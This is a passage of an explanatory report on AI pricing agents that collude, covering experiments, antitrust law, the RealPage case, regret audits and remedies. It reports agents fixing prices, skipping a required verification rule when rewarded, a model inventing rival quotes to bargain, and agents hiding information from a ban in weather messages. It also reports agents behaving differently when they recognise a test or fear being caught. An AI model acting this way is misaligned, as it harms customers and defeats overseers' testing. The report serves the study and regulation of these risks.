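If the reward continued, joint acceptance usually returned. It re-formed within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always reached joint acceptance, with or without an experienced agent. Joint acceptance also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer used a different model.

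In the GPT-6-Luna pairs, joint acceptance seems to have come sooner because the experienced agent was already accepting, not because it corrupted the newcomer. Newcomers with an experienced partner accepted in 40% of their verdicts, compared with 31% for agents in pairs where both were new, so they learned from the reward at nearly the usual pace. Their experienced partners accepted in 75%. If the two decided independently, both would accept in 30% of episodes, close to the measured 33%. The same calculation for two new agents gives about 10%, and the measured figure was 12%. The newcomer clearly accepted more often beside an experienced partner only in the Gemini pairs.

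This behaviour looks more like skipping a pointless form than running a cartel. The agents were ignoring a rule that they couldn't satisfy, and most of the work they accepted was sound. When Cahyono planted faulty work and told the colluding agents that complete logs could now be sent, they accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. In a further test, GPT-6-Luna agents never lied to an auditor to protect a partner. The lesson for markets is that a habit may outlast its cause, though this depends on the task. When five GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code, joint acceptance fell to 1 episode in 25 after they were told that the reward had stopped.

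### The same test with prices

Cahyono also tried the method on pricing, in a pilot that used the two-seller game and profit prompt of Fish and colleagues. Five pairs of GPT-6-Luna sellers set prices for 30 periods. Cahyono counted a pair as colluding once both sellers had twice charged between about $1.70 and $2.31. This range runs from halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices to 20% above the monopoly price. Three pairs met this test, and the other two were charging prices above the range.

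The three colluding pairs each continued for ten more periods. When both sellers stayed, prices were in the range in all 30 periods. When one seller was replaced, prices were in the range in 9 of 30 periods, and when both were replaced, in 1 of 30.

Replacing the sellers seems to have broken up the coordination, but customers gained nothing. The new sellers opened near the highest price the prompt mentioned, which was above the monopoly level. In the checking task, fresh agents returned to following the rule. Fresh agents in the pricing game had no competitive starting point to return to, so the pilot can't separate a persistent habit from a high opening price. Three markets are also too few for firm conclusions.

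### What makes an agent change its stance

An agent's stance can depend on the other agents it meets, which its operator doesn't choose. In Bichler and colleagues' market, an LLM agent held a high price when its rival raised its price too, but gave up when the rival kept undercutting it. When Cahyono replaced some agents with the reward still running, an experienced GPT-6-Luna agent accepted 75% of the time beside a new GPT-6-Luna partner and 36% beside a new Gemini partner, although both kinds of newcomer accepted equally often. Perhaps Gemini's summaries were less convincing.

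Telling the agent that it had a new partner made no difference. With the reward stopped, it accepted 73% of the time whether or not Cahyono announced the change, and it never mentioned the change in its stated reasons. At least for this model, the partner's behavior seems to have mattered more than its identity. The Arena provides little evidence on this point because its agents knew they were dealing with other AI systems but not which models.

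Agents also respond to signs that someone is watching. Both penalties in the table of Cahyono's results deduct 10 points, but joint acceptance among GPT-6-Luna pairs fell to 19% when the penalty came with a message from an auditor, compared with 66% when it was unexplained. The message also named the violation, so some agents may just have learned what they were losing points for. The message had a smaller effect on the other two models, with joint acceptance falling to 82% among DeepSeek pairs and 86% among Gemini pairs, and the fall for Gemini could be chance.

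Opus 4.8's written reasoning in the Arena is consistent with this. Before joining one price agreement, it wrote, "is this 'collusion' something I'd get reported for?" It decided that the simulation allowed the agreement and joined. Another time, it turned down an agreement as risky and probably against the rules. Andon Labs contrasts this with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused on the grounds that ethics mattered more than short-term gain. If an agent avoids collusion for fear of being caught, its stance depends on how likely it thinks that is.

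Some agents also take into account that the market is simulated. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because customers were part of the simulation. In one run it ruled out price fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization". Such reasoning doesn't always predict what a model does, as with talk of price wars, but it makes it hard to assume that a model would behave the same way in a real market as in a simulated one.

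Once the habit had formed in the checking task, stopping the reward without notice or adding an unexplained 10-point deduction made no clear difference to any of the three models. Neither the Arena games nor the pricing pilot included such a test. Cahyono's auction pilot did remove the chief executive's pressure, but prices in that market had little room to change.

### What testing before use can miss

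A firm that tests its agent in 100 simulated markets and sees no collusion would normally conclude that the agent colludes in less than about 3% of markets. That conclusion is justified only if the agent behaves the same way in tests and in use.

Suppose instead that an agent recognises 95% of tests and never colludes in those, but colludes in 60% of the markets it takes to be real. It will then collude in 5% × 60% = 3% of tests. In 100 tests, the firm will see about three cases of collusion and estimate a rate of 3%, when the true rate in use is 60%. Running 10,000 tests would make the firm more confident in its estimate without bringing it closer to the true rate.

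The error can also go the other way. A model that fixes prices because it believes nobody will be hurt might refuse when the customers are real. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers at Andon Labs acknowledge that the models knew they were in a simulation. Lukas Petersson, the company's co-founder, argues that this is no reason to dismiss the results, because people can usually tell a game from real life but nobody has shown that current models reliably can. His argument justifies treating the Arena's cartels as a warning, but not using their frequency to predict how often cartels would form in real markets.

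An agent can pass a test and collude later even if it never suspects it is being tested. Cahyono's pairs behaved perfectly when they were new and had no reward. With the reward, his selected GPT-6-Luna and Gemini pairs took six or seven episodes on average to reach their second joint acceptance, so a three-episode test would have missed many of them. The result can also depend on the rival used in the test. In the June Arena games, Opus 4.8 joined price agreements but never proposed one. A test against GPT-5.5 alone might have shown no collusion, because neither model would have started it.

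Results also don't carry over well from one test to another. TechFeed notes that Anthropic described Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models only days before reports that the model had invented competitors' quotes to bargain with suppliers in Arena games. Both findings can be accurate, since they come from different situations.

Firms can make their tests more demanding by giving an agent a long history before the test starts and pairing it with a rival that proposes an agreement. This would catch agents that change with experience or in response to other agents' behaviour, but not those that behave differently because they recognise a test. To catch those, somebody has to keep checking prices and messages after the agent starts work.

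### Changes the operator wanted

Operators want their agents to change stance in some situations. The carrier in the freight market would want its agent to lower its price when shippers are scarce, and the workshop would want its agent to be more open with a supplier that has kept its promises. In each case the operator could write down in advance when the agent should change its stance and how.

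Nobody instructed GPT-6-Luna to keep accepting summaries after the reward had stopped, or GPT-5.6 Sol to propose a price floor and then undercut it. An operator's responsibility for such behaviour depends partly on how easily the operator could have foreseen it. Since at least February 2026, public examples have shown what may happen when a firm tells its agent to maximise profit and lets it email competitors. A firm that tested its agent carefully and then received an updated model from its provider had much less warning. A firm also cannot control its rival's agent, and in several of these experiments a change in the rival was enough to change the price.

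## What can law, audits and market rules do?

An operator may profit when its rivals' agents keep prices high, so courts, competition authorities and the platforms that host sellers are partly responsible for keeping prices down. They have strong powers against firms that agree on prices, but much weaker ones against agents that reach high prices by watching each other.

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. EU law also forbids "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing, without making a full agreement. This broader rule still requires direct or indirect contact between the firms. Each firm may adapt on its own to what its rivals do. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) traces the US position through case law. Courts found illegal collusion without explicit communication in 1939 and 1946,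 but in 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". A court can still infer an agreement from parallel prices, but only with further evidence that the firms did not act independently.

Courts have a practical reason for this. In a 1988 case, Judge Breyer accepted that such pricing is undesirable but saw no workable remedy, because a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors are likely to react.

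### Four cases under existing law

If people form a cartel and use agents to carry it out, the agents make no legal difference. The CMA cites its 2016 finding that two online poster sellers colluded by agreeing not to undercut each other on Amazon and using pricing software to keep to the agreement.

Rivals that use the same pricing service run a legal risk if the service passes information between them or they know that it coordinates their prices. In the Eturas case, a Lithuanian travel-booking system told travel agencies that it would cap their online discounts at 3%. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that agencies aware of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it. Exchanging information through a software supplier can also be illegal under UK law. The risk is much lower for firms that independently buy the same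 software and share nothing through it.

If agents agree on price floors in messages, as Anthropic's did, the messages look much like those of an ordinary cartel. It is an open question whether the firms are responsible for an agreement that no person made or knew about. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm is liable for what its algorithm does, just as it is for an employee or consultant working under its direction. On that view, an operator can't defend itself by saying it only asked its agents for profit. Finding the messages may be harder than assigning liability. The CMA cites research in which agents told not to share sensitive information hid it in a message about the weather.

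Agents that only watch prices usually fall outside these rules, even if each punishes the other's price cuts. In the UK, the CMA may still be able to remedy this coordination through a market investigation, without establishing whether the firms reached a common understanding.

### RealPage

The largest US case concerns rivals that used the same pricing service. The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords in January 2025. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out two alleged agreements, one to share confidential data through the software and another to use software that the landlords knew RealPage had designed to align their prices. The second theory could apply even if the landlords shared no confidential data.

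RealPage settled in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, so the case did not decide whether the second theory is legally valid.

The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets different limits on the data RealPage can use to recommend rents and to train its models. When its software recommends a rent, it generally can't use confidential data from other owners' buildings. RealPage can train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from current leases. It also can't train its existing models to identify differences between areas smaller than a state. As an exception, a building with less than two years of its own data can use data from a building in another metropolitan area if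 its owner has nothing comparable.

Other terms require that landlords be free to reject a recommended rent, and that any daily limits on how much the software can change it be the same for increases and decreases. Suppose the software could raise a rent by 5% a day but lower it by only 2%. If demand swung enough to hit the two limits on alternate days, the recommended rent would rise by about 2.9% every two days, even if demand was no higher on average. With a 5% limit in both directions, it would barely change.

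The settlement does more to stop information sharing than to stop software from recommending high rents. RealPage can still use public asking rents and train models on older data from many landlords. Calder-Wang and Kim's evidence of joint pricing included users of LRO, which relied less on private data. In *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, the law firm Taft told landlords that they could carry on mostly as before. A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* said the deal gave algorithmic price-fixing a green light. Both may underestimate the settlement's rules on software design. A court-appointed monitor will check compliance with them for three years.

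Renters have also brought claims. On 15 October 2026, a Tennessee court gave final approval to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and management companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025*. The companies deny wrongdoing, and the claims against RealPage continue. The payments will depend partly on estimated overcharges, which range from 2% to 13% across local markets.

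### California and New York

An amendment to the Cartwright Act, California's main competition law, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", which Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability* describes as a method, used by two or more persons, that relies on competitor data to influence prices or other terms of sale. The amendment prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and it prohibits coercing someone into adopting the price the algorithm recommends (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 16729*, 2026).

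The law defines a common pricing algorithm broadly but prohibits its use only in narrow cases. Two Amazon sellers that buy the same repricing tool appear to meet the definition, because the tool reads rivals' prices, but they break this law only if there is also a conspiracy or coercion. According to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025), legislators dropped an early draft's ban on algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data.

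The change to court procedure may matter more. Customers who allege a conspiracy in a federal case must include facts that tend to rule out independent action, but in California they now need only facts that make a conspiracy plausible, according to Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*. Customers rarely know how a seller's software works before a court orders the seller to hand over documents, so the lower requirement could determine whether anyone ever examines it. A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for companies to $6 million and added civil penalties of up to $1 million (Alston & Bird, 2025).

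New York went further, but only for housing. Its law took effect on 15 December 2025 and applies to software that performs a "coordinating function" between landlords. According to *Algorithmic Pricing* (Rosen, 2025), a landlord can make an unlawful agreement by setting rents "knowingly or with reckless disregard" in the ways the law describes. Because the law treats certain uses of software as an agreement, tenants need not find evidence that landlords talked to each other. Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) describes another New York law, which requires merchants to disclose when an algorithm has used personal data to set a customer's price but does not address coordination between sellers.

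### Agreement, design or price

Lawyers and economists disagree about whether liability should depend on an agreement, on how the software works or on the price it produces. The best argument for requiring an agreement is that firms can tell in advance what is forbidden. For example, a shop can read a rival's price online and adjust its own, knowing that this is legal. But under this rule, two firms can also keep prices at the monopoly level without breaking the law, as long as their agents never communicate.

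Harrington proposed banning pricing algorithms that have certain properties, such as punishing a rival's price cut. The ban would cover agents that collude by watching prices. An authority can inspect or test software, whereas a court can't observe a manager's thoughts. Hartline and colleagues object that reading the code is expensive, could expose trade secrets and reveals little about a neural network. They add that a firm could design its software to comply only when tested, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines.

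Punishment is also hard to distinguish from ordinary price matching under a rule based on design. In the two-seller pricing game, a seller that fully matches a rival's price cut lowers its price by much more than would maximize its short-run profit. But suppose the cheapest seller gets every sale, each unit costs 2 and the rival cuts from 8 to 7. A seller that stays at 8 earns nothing, while one that matches earns 2.5. A ban on matching would stop the seller from competing. An authority would therefore need to know how customers respond to price to tell which pricing rule was harmful.

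Keppo and colleagues would judge the outcome instead, which would also cover learning failures and sellers that reprice at different speeds. But a price can also be high for a good reason. If one seller in the pricing game raises its product's quality from 2 to 2.2, its Nash price rises from 1.47 to about 1.55. An authority that fined every price above 1.47 would punish the seller for improving its product.

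Looking for an agreement is a good test for collusion when agents send messages or share confidential data, because these leave evidence. For agents that only watch prices, requiring firms to change their software seems fairer than fining them for past conduct, at least where nobody could have foreseen the result.

### Auditing a seller for regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose testing whether a seller could have earned more by charging different prices, given what its rivals charged. A competing seller should do about as well as it can against its rivals' current prices, while a colluding seller passes up profitable price cuts. The test requires neither the software's code nor proof of an agreement.

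Suppose a seller's product costs it 2 and the cheapest seller gets every sale, with one unit sold per round. The seller's rival always charges 8. The seller itself charges 8 in 90% of rounds and 7 in the other 10%, chosen at random. An audit of 1,000 rounds would work as follows:

1. The seller hands over the price it charged in each round, the quantity it sold, and the probability with which its software chose each price. At 8, it sold 450 units over 900 rounds. At 7, it sold 100 units over 100 rounds.
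2. The auditor estimates what each price would have sold if the seller had always charged it. To do this, the auditor divides each sale by the probability of the price charged. A sale at 7 counts ten times, so the estimate is one unit per round at 7 and half a unit at 8.
3. For each price the seller charged, the auditor looks for a better one. Replacing 8 with 7 would have raised profit from 3 to 5 in 90% of rounds, for an average gain of 1.8 per round. Replacing 7 with 8 would have gained nothing. The seller's regret is 1.8.
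4. The auditor may not know the cost exactly. If it could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5, the auditor uses the figure that favours the seller most. At a cost of 2.5, the regret is about 1.6.
5. The auditor adds a margin of error and compares the total with a limit. If the limit is 1, the seller fails.

The test checks each price separately because a seller can hide collusion behind an average. Hartline and colleagues give an example with two sellers in which seller 1's product costs it 0.10 and seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. This earns it 0.178 per buyer on average, slightly more than the 0.177 it could have earned with the best single price, so a test that made only this comparison would miss the collusion. The audit detects that seller 1 would have earned about 0.013 more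 by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

The original audit required a seller to try every possible price occasionally. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes that requirement. For a price the seller never tried, the auditor assumes the highest sales consistent with the data. A seller that always charges 8 therefore can't pass the audit on the grounds that its sales at 7 are unknown. It has to supply evidence that a lower price would not have been more profitable.

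### What the audit misses

The audit depends heavily on what the auditor knows about costs. Suppose both sellers in the pricing game charge the monopoly price of 1.925. Their cost is 1, but if it were 1.53, that price would be each seller's most profitable response to the other. An auditor who thought a cost of 1.53 was possible would have to pass both.

Hartline and colleagues found this problem in a simulation with Q-learning sellers. One seller had a cost of 0.10 and usually ended up charging 0.60, when the Nash price was 0.50. Its estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a limit of 0.006, the seller would pass the audit if the auditor considered 0.30 a realistic cost and fail otherwise. The seller need not have lied, since its software had used the true cost. The auditor would have to investigate the seller's actual costs, which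 makes the method less simple.

The audit also needs a lot of data. In the example with prices of 7 and 8, Hartline and colleagues' formula guarantees 95% reliability only after about 1.3 million rounds, which would take more than two years if prices were set every minute. Fewer rounds might be enough in practice. The method therefore suits busy online markets better than apartment rentals.

Sellers can also fail the audit without colluding. A seller that has stopped experimenting and never discovered that a price cut would raise its profit has high regret. Hartline and colleagues accept this because good pricing software is available and a firm has no legitimate reason to use software that fails to find the best price. Customers would also benefit if such sellers corrected the mistake. A seller that charges too little to maximise current profit, perhaps to attract customers who will return,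 has regret too, but a regulator worried about high prices could ignore that kind.

Slow sellers are harder to judge. In Brown and MacKay's market, the slow seller charges 0.714 but could earn about 0.002 more by charging 0.670 if the fast seller's price stayed fixed. A strict audit would count this forgone profit as regret, although the slow seller is only anticipating its rival's normal reaction. Hartline and colleagues regard such high prices as collusion, a broader definition than the strict one.

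The audit does cover the case in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' theorem, where prices are high without threats. The seller that learns has little regret, but the one that draws its prices from a fixed mix has a lot. If every seller in a market passes the audit with its true cost, prices can't stay above the competitive range.

### Platforms that reward price cuts

A platform can also reward sellers that cut prices by giving them more exposure to customers. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest studied such rules in a 2023 paper on platform design, using theory and simulated Q-learning sellers.

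In a simple version for the two-seller pricing game, the platform shows buyers only the cheapest offer and picks at random if prices are equal. The most profitable joint price is then about 1.80, and each seller earns 0.276. By charging slightly less, one seller could take every sale and double its profit. Without the rule, the most profitable cut from the monopoly price raises a seller's profit by only 22%.

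Patient agents could still collude under this rule. If both sellers would respond to a price cut by lowering their prices to cost, they can keep the high price with a discount factor of 0.5 or more, compared with 0.39 without the rule. If they did, customers would be worse off than before, because they would see one product instead of two. The average buyer's gain would be 0.29 at the joint price of 1.80, compared with 0.33 at the ordinary monopoly price.

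Johnson and colleagues found that lowering prices in simulations might require rules that depend on sellers' past behaviour and treat them unequally. For example, a platform could keep favouring a seller that has cut its price even after a rival matches the cut, so the rival can't easily punish the seller by winning back customers. The simulated agents also could no longer take turns serving customers and share the profits.

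This happens only if the platform wants lower prices. One that charges sellers a percentage of each sale might prefer higher prices if they bring in more revenue. A platform that favours past price-cutters could also keep out a new seller with a better offer, so an authority would have reason to check the details.

### Warnings, penalties and an extra seller

Telling an agent not to collude takes much less effort. The CMA suggests that firms using LLMs for pricing consider adding explicit anti-collusion instructions and test how their agents respond to differently worded prompts. The evidence on whether such instructions work is mixed.

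*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (September 2026) compared a warning, a penalty and the entry of a third seller in the two-seller pricing game. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 and used Fish and colleagues' profit and undercutting prompts, with seven runs per condition. The warning told agents that someone was monitoring the market. The penalty grew with the price and with how long it had stayed above the Nash level, and the agents saw only its effect on their profits. The third seller charged random prices around the old Nash price of 1.47.

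| Measure | Price, profit prompt | Price, undercutting prompt | Nash price | Profit-prompt runs above Nash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 | 3 of 7 |
| Extra seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 | 0 of 7 |

The penalty is based on Harrington's 2005 model of cartels. A fixed fine costs a cartel the same whether it overcharges by 1% or 30%, so in that model it doesn't affect the price the cartel eventually settles on. Damages that grow with the overcharge give the cartel a reason to lower its price. In the experiment, the penalty took less than 5% of profit on average under the profit prompt, and the agents' notes showed no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. But the experimenter knew the Nash and monopoly prices, which a real authority would have to estimate. The penalty also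 applied to any high price, whatever its cause.

The extra seller had the largest effect, but part of this was ordinary competition, because a third product lowers the Nash price. The two LLM agents priced below even the new Nash price, so they were giving up profit. The study used one model and seven runs per condition, so the ranking could change in a larger study.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared written and enforced rules in their quantity-setting markets. A written ban in the prompt brought no reliable improvement. When a separate program looked for evidence of coordination and imposed published sanctions, the share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50% to about 6%. Unlike the written ban, the enforced rules lowered the profit agents could expect from colluding.

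A single seller can sometimes break up collusion without any authority. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan studied markets in which most sellers use AI agents that sustain high prices, and found that one seller setting its own prices with a no-regret strategy could be enough to bring prices down. It is hard to find a firm that wants this role, because in the pricing game a seller that leaves the monopoly price earns more at first but much less once both charge the Nash price. An authority could still protect such firms, for instance by closely reviewing a merger that would remove one.

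### What the remedies would do to useful cooperation

A remedy can also prevent deals that benefit everyone, such as an agreement between the workshop and its supplier on a later delivery. The table shows which high prices each remedy could lower and how it might affect such deals.

| Remedy | High prices it could lower | Effect on useful cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on agreements between rivals | Explicit collusion, including through agents' messages | Small, if rivals can still agree on things like common plugs |
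| Limits on shared data | Coordination through confidential information | Could prevent forecasts that help firms match supply to demand |
| Regret audit | Tacit collusion and learning failures, if costs are known | Could fail a seller that lowers its price to keep a partner |
| Exposure for price cuts | Collusion that depends on punishing cuts | Leaves bargaining alone but may hide products that some buyers prefer |
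| Written ban in the prompt | Uncertain | Could make an agent refuse harmless deals if the wording is vague |
| Penalty for high prices | Any kind, if the Nash price is known | Could discourage joint work that improves a product and justifies a higher price |
| Extra or independent seller | Coordination that needs every seller to take part | None |

A remedy aimed at rivals' prices leaves the workshop and its supplier free to exchange information about costs and delivery. A general ban on agents sharing information would stop that exchange, and the two could lose the 16 they gain by moving delivery from this week to next week. Operators can make the same distinction by letting an agent talk to suppliers and customers but blocking messages to rivals about prices. The block would stop explicit agreements, but it would not stop agents from learning to respond to each other's public prices.
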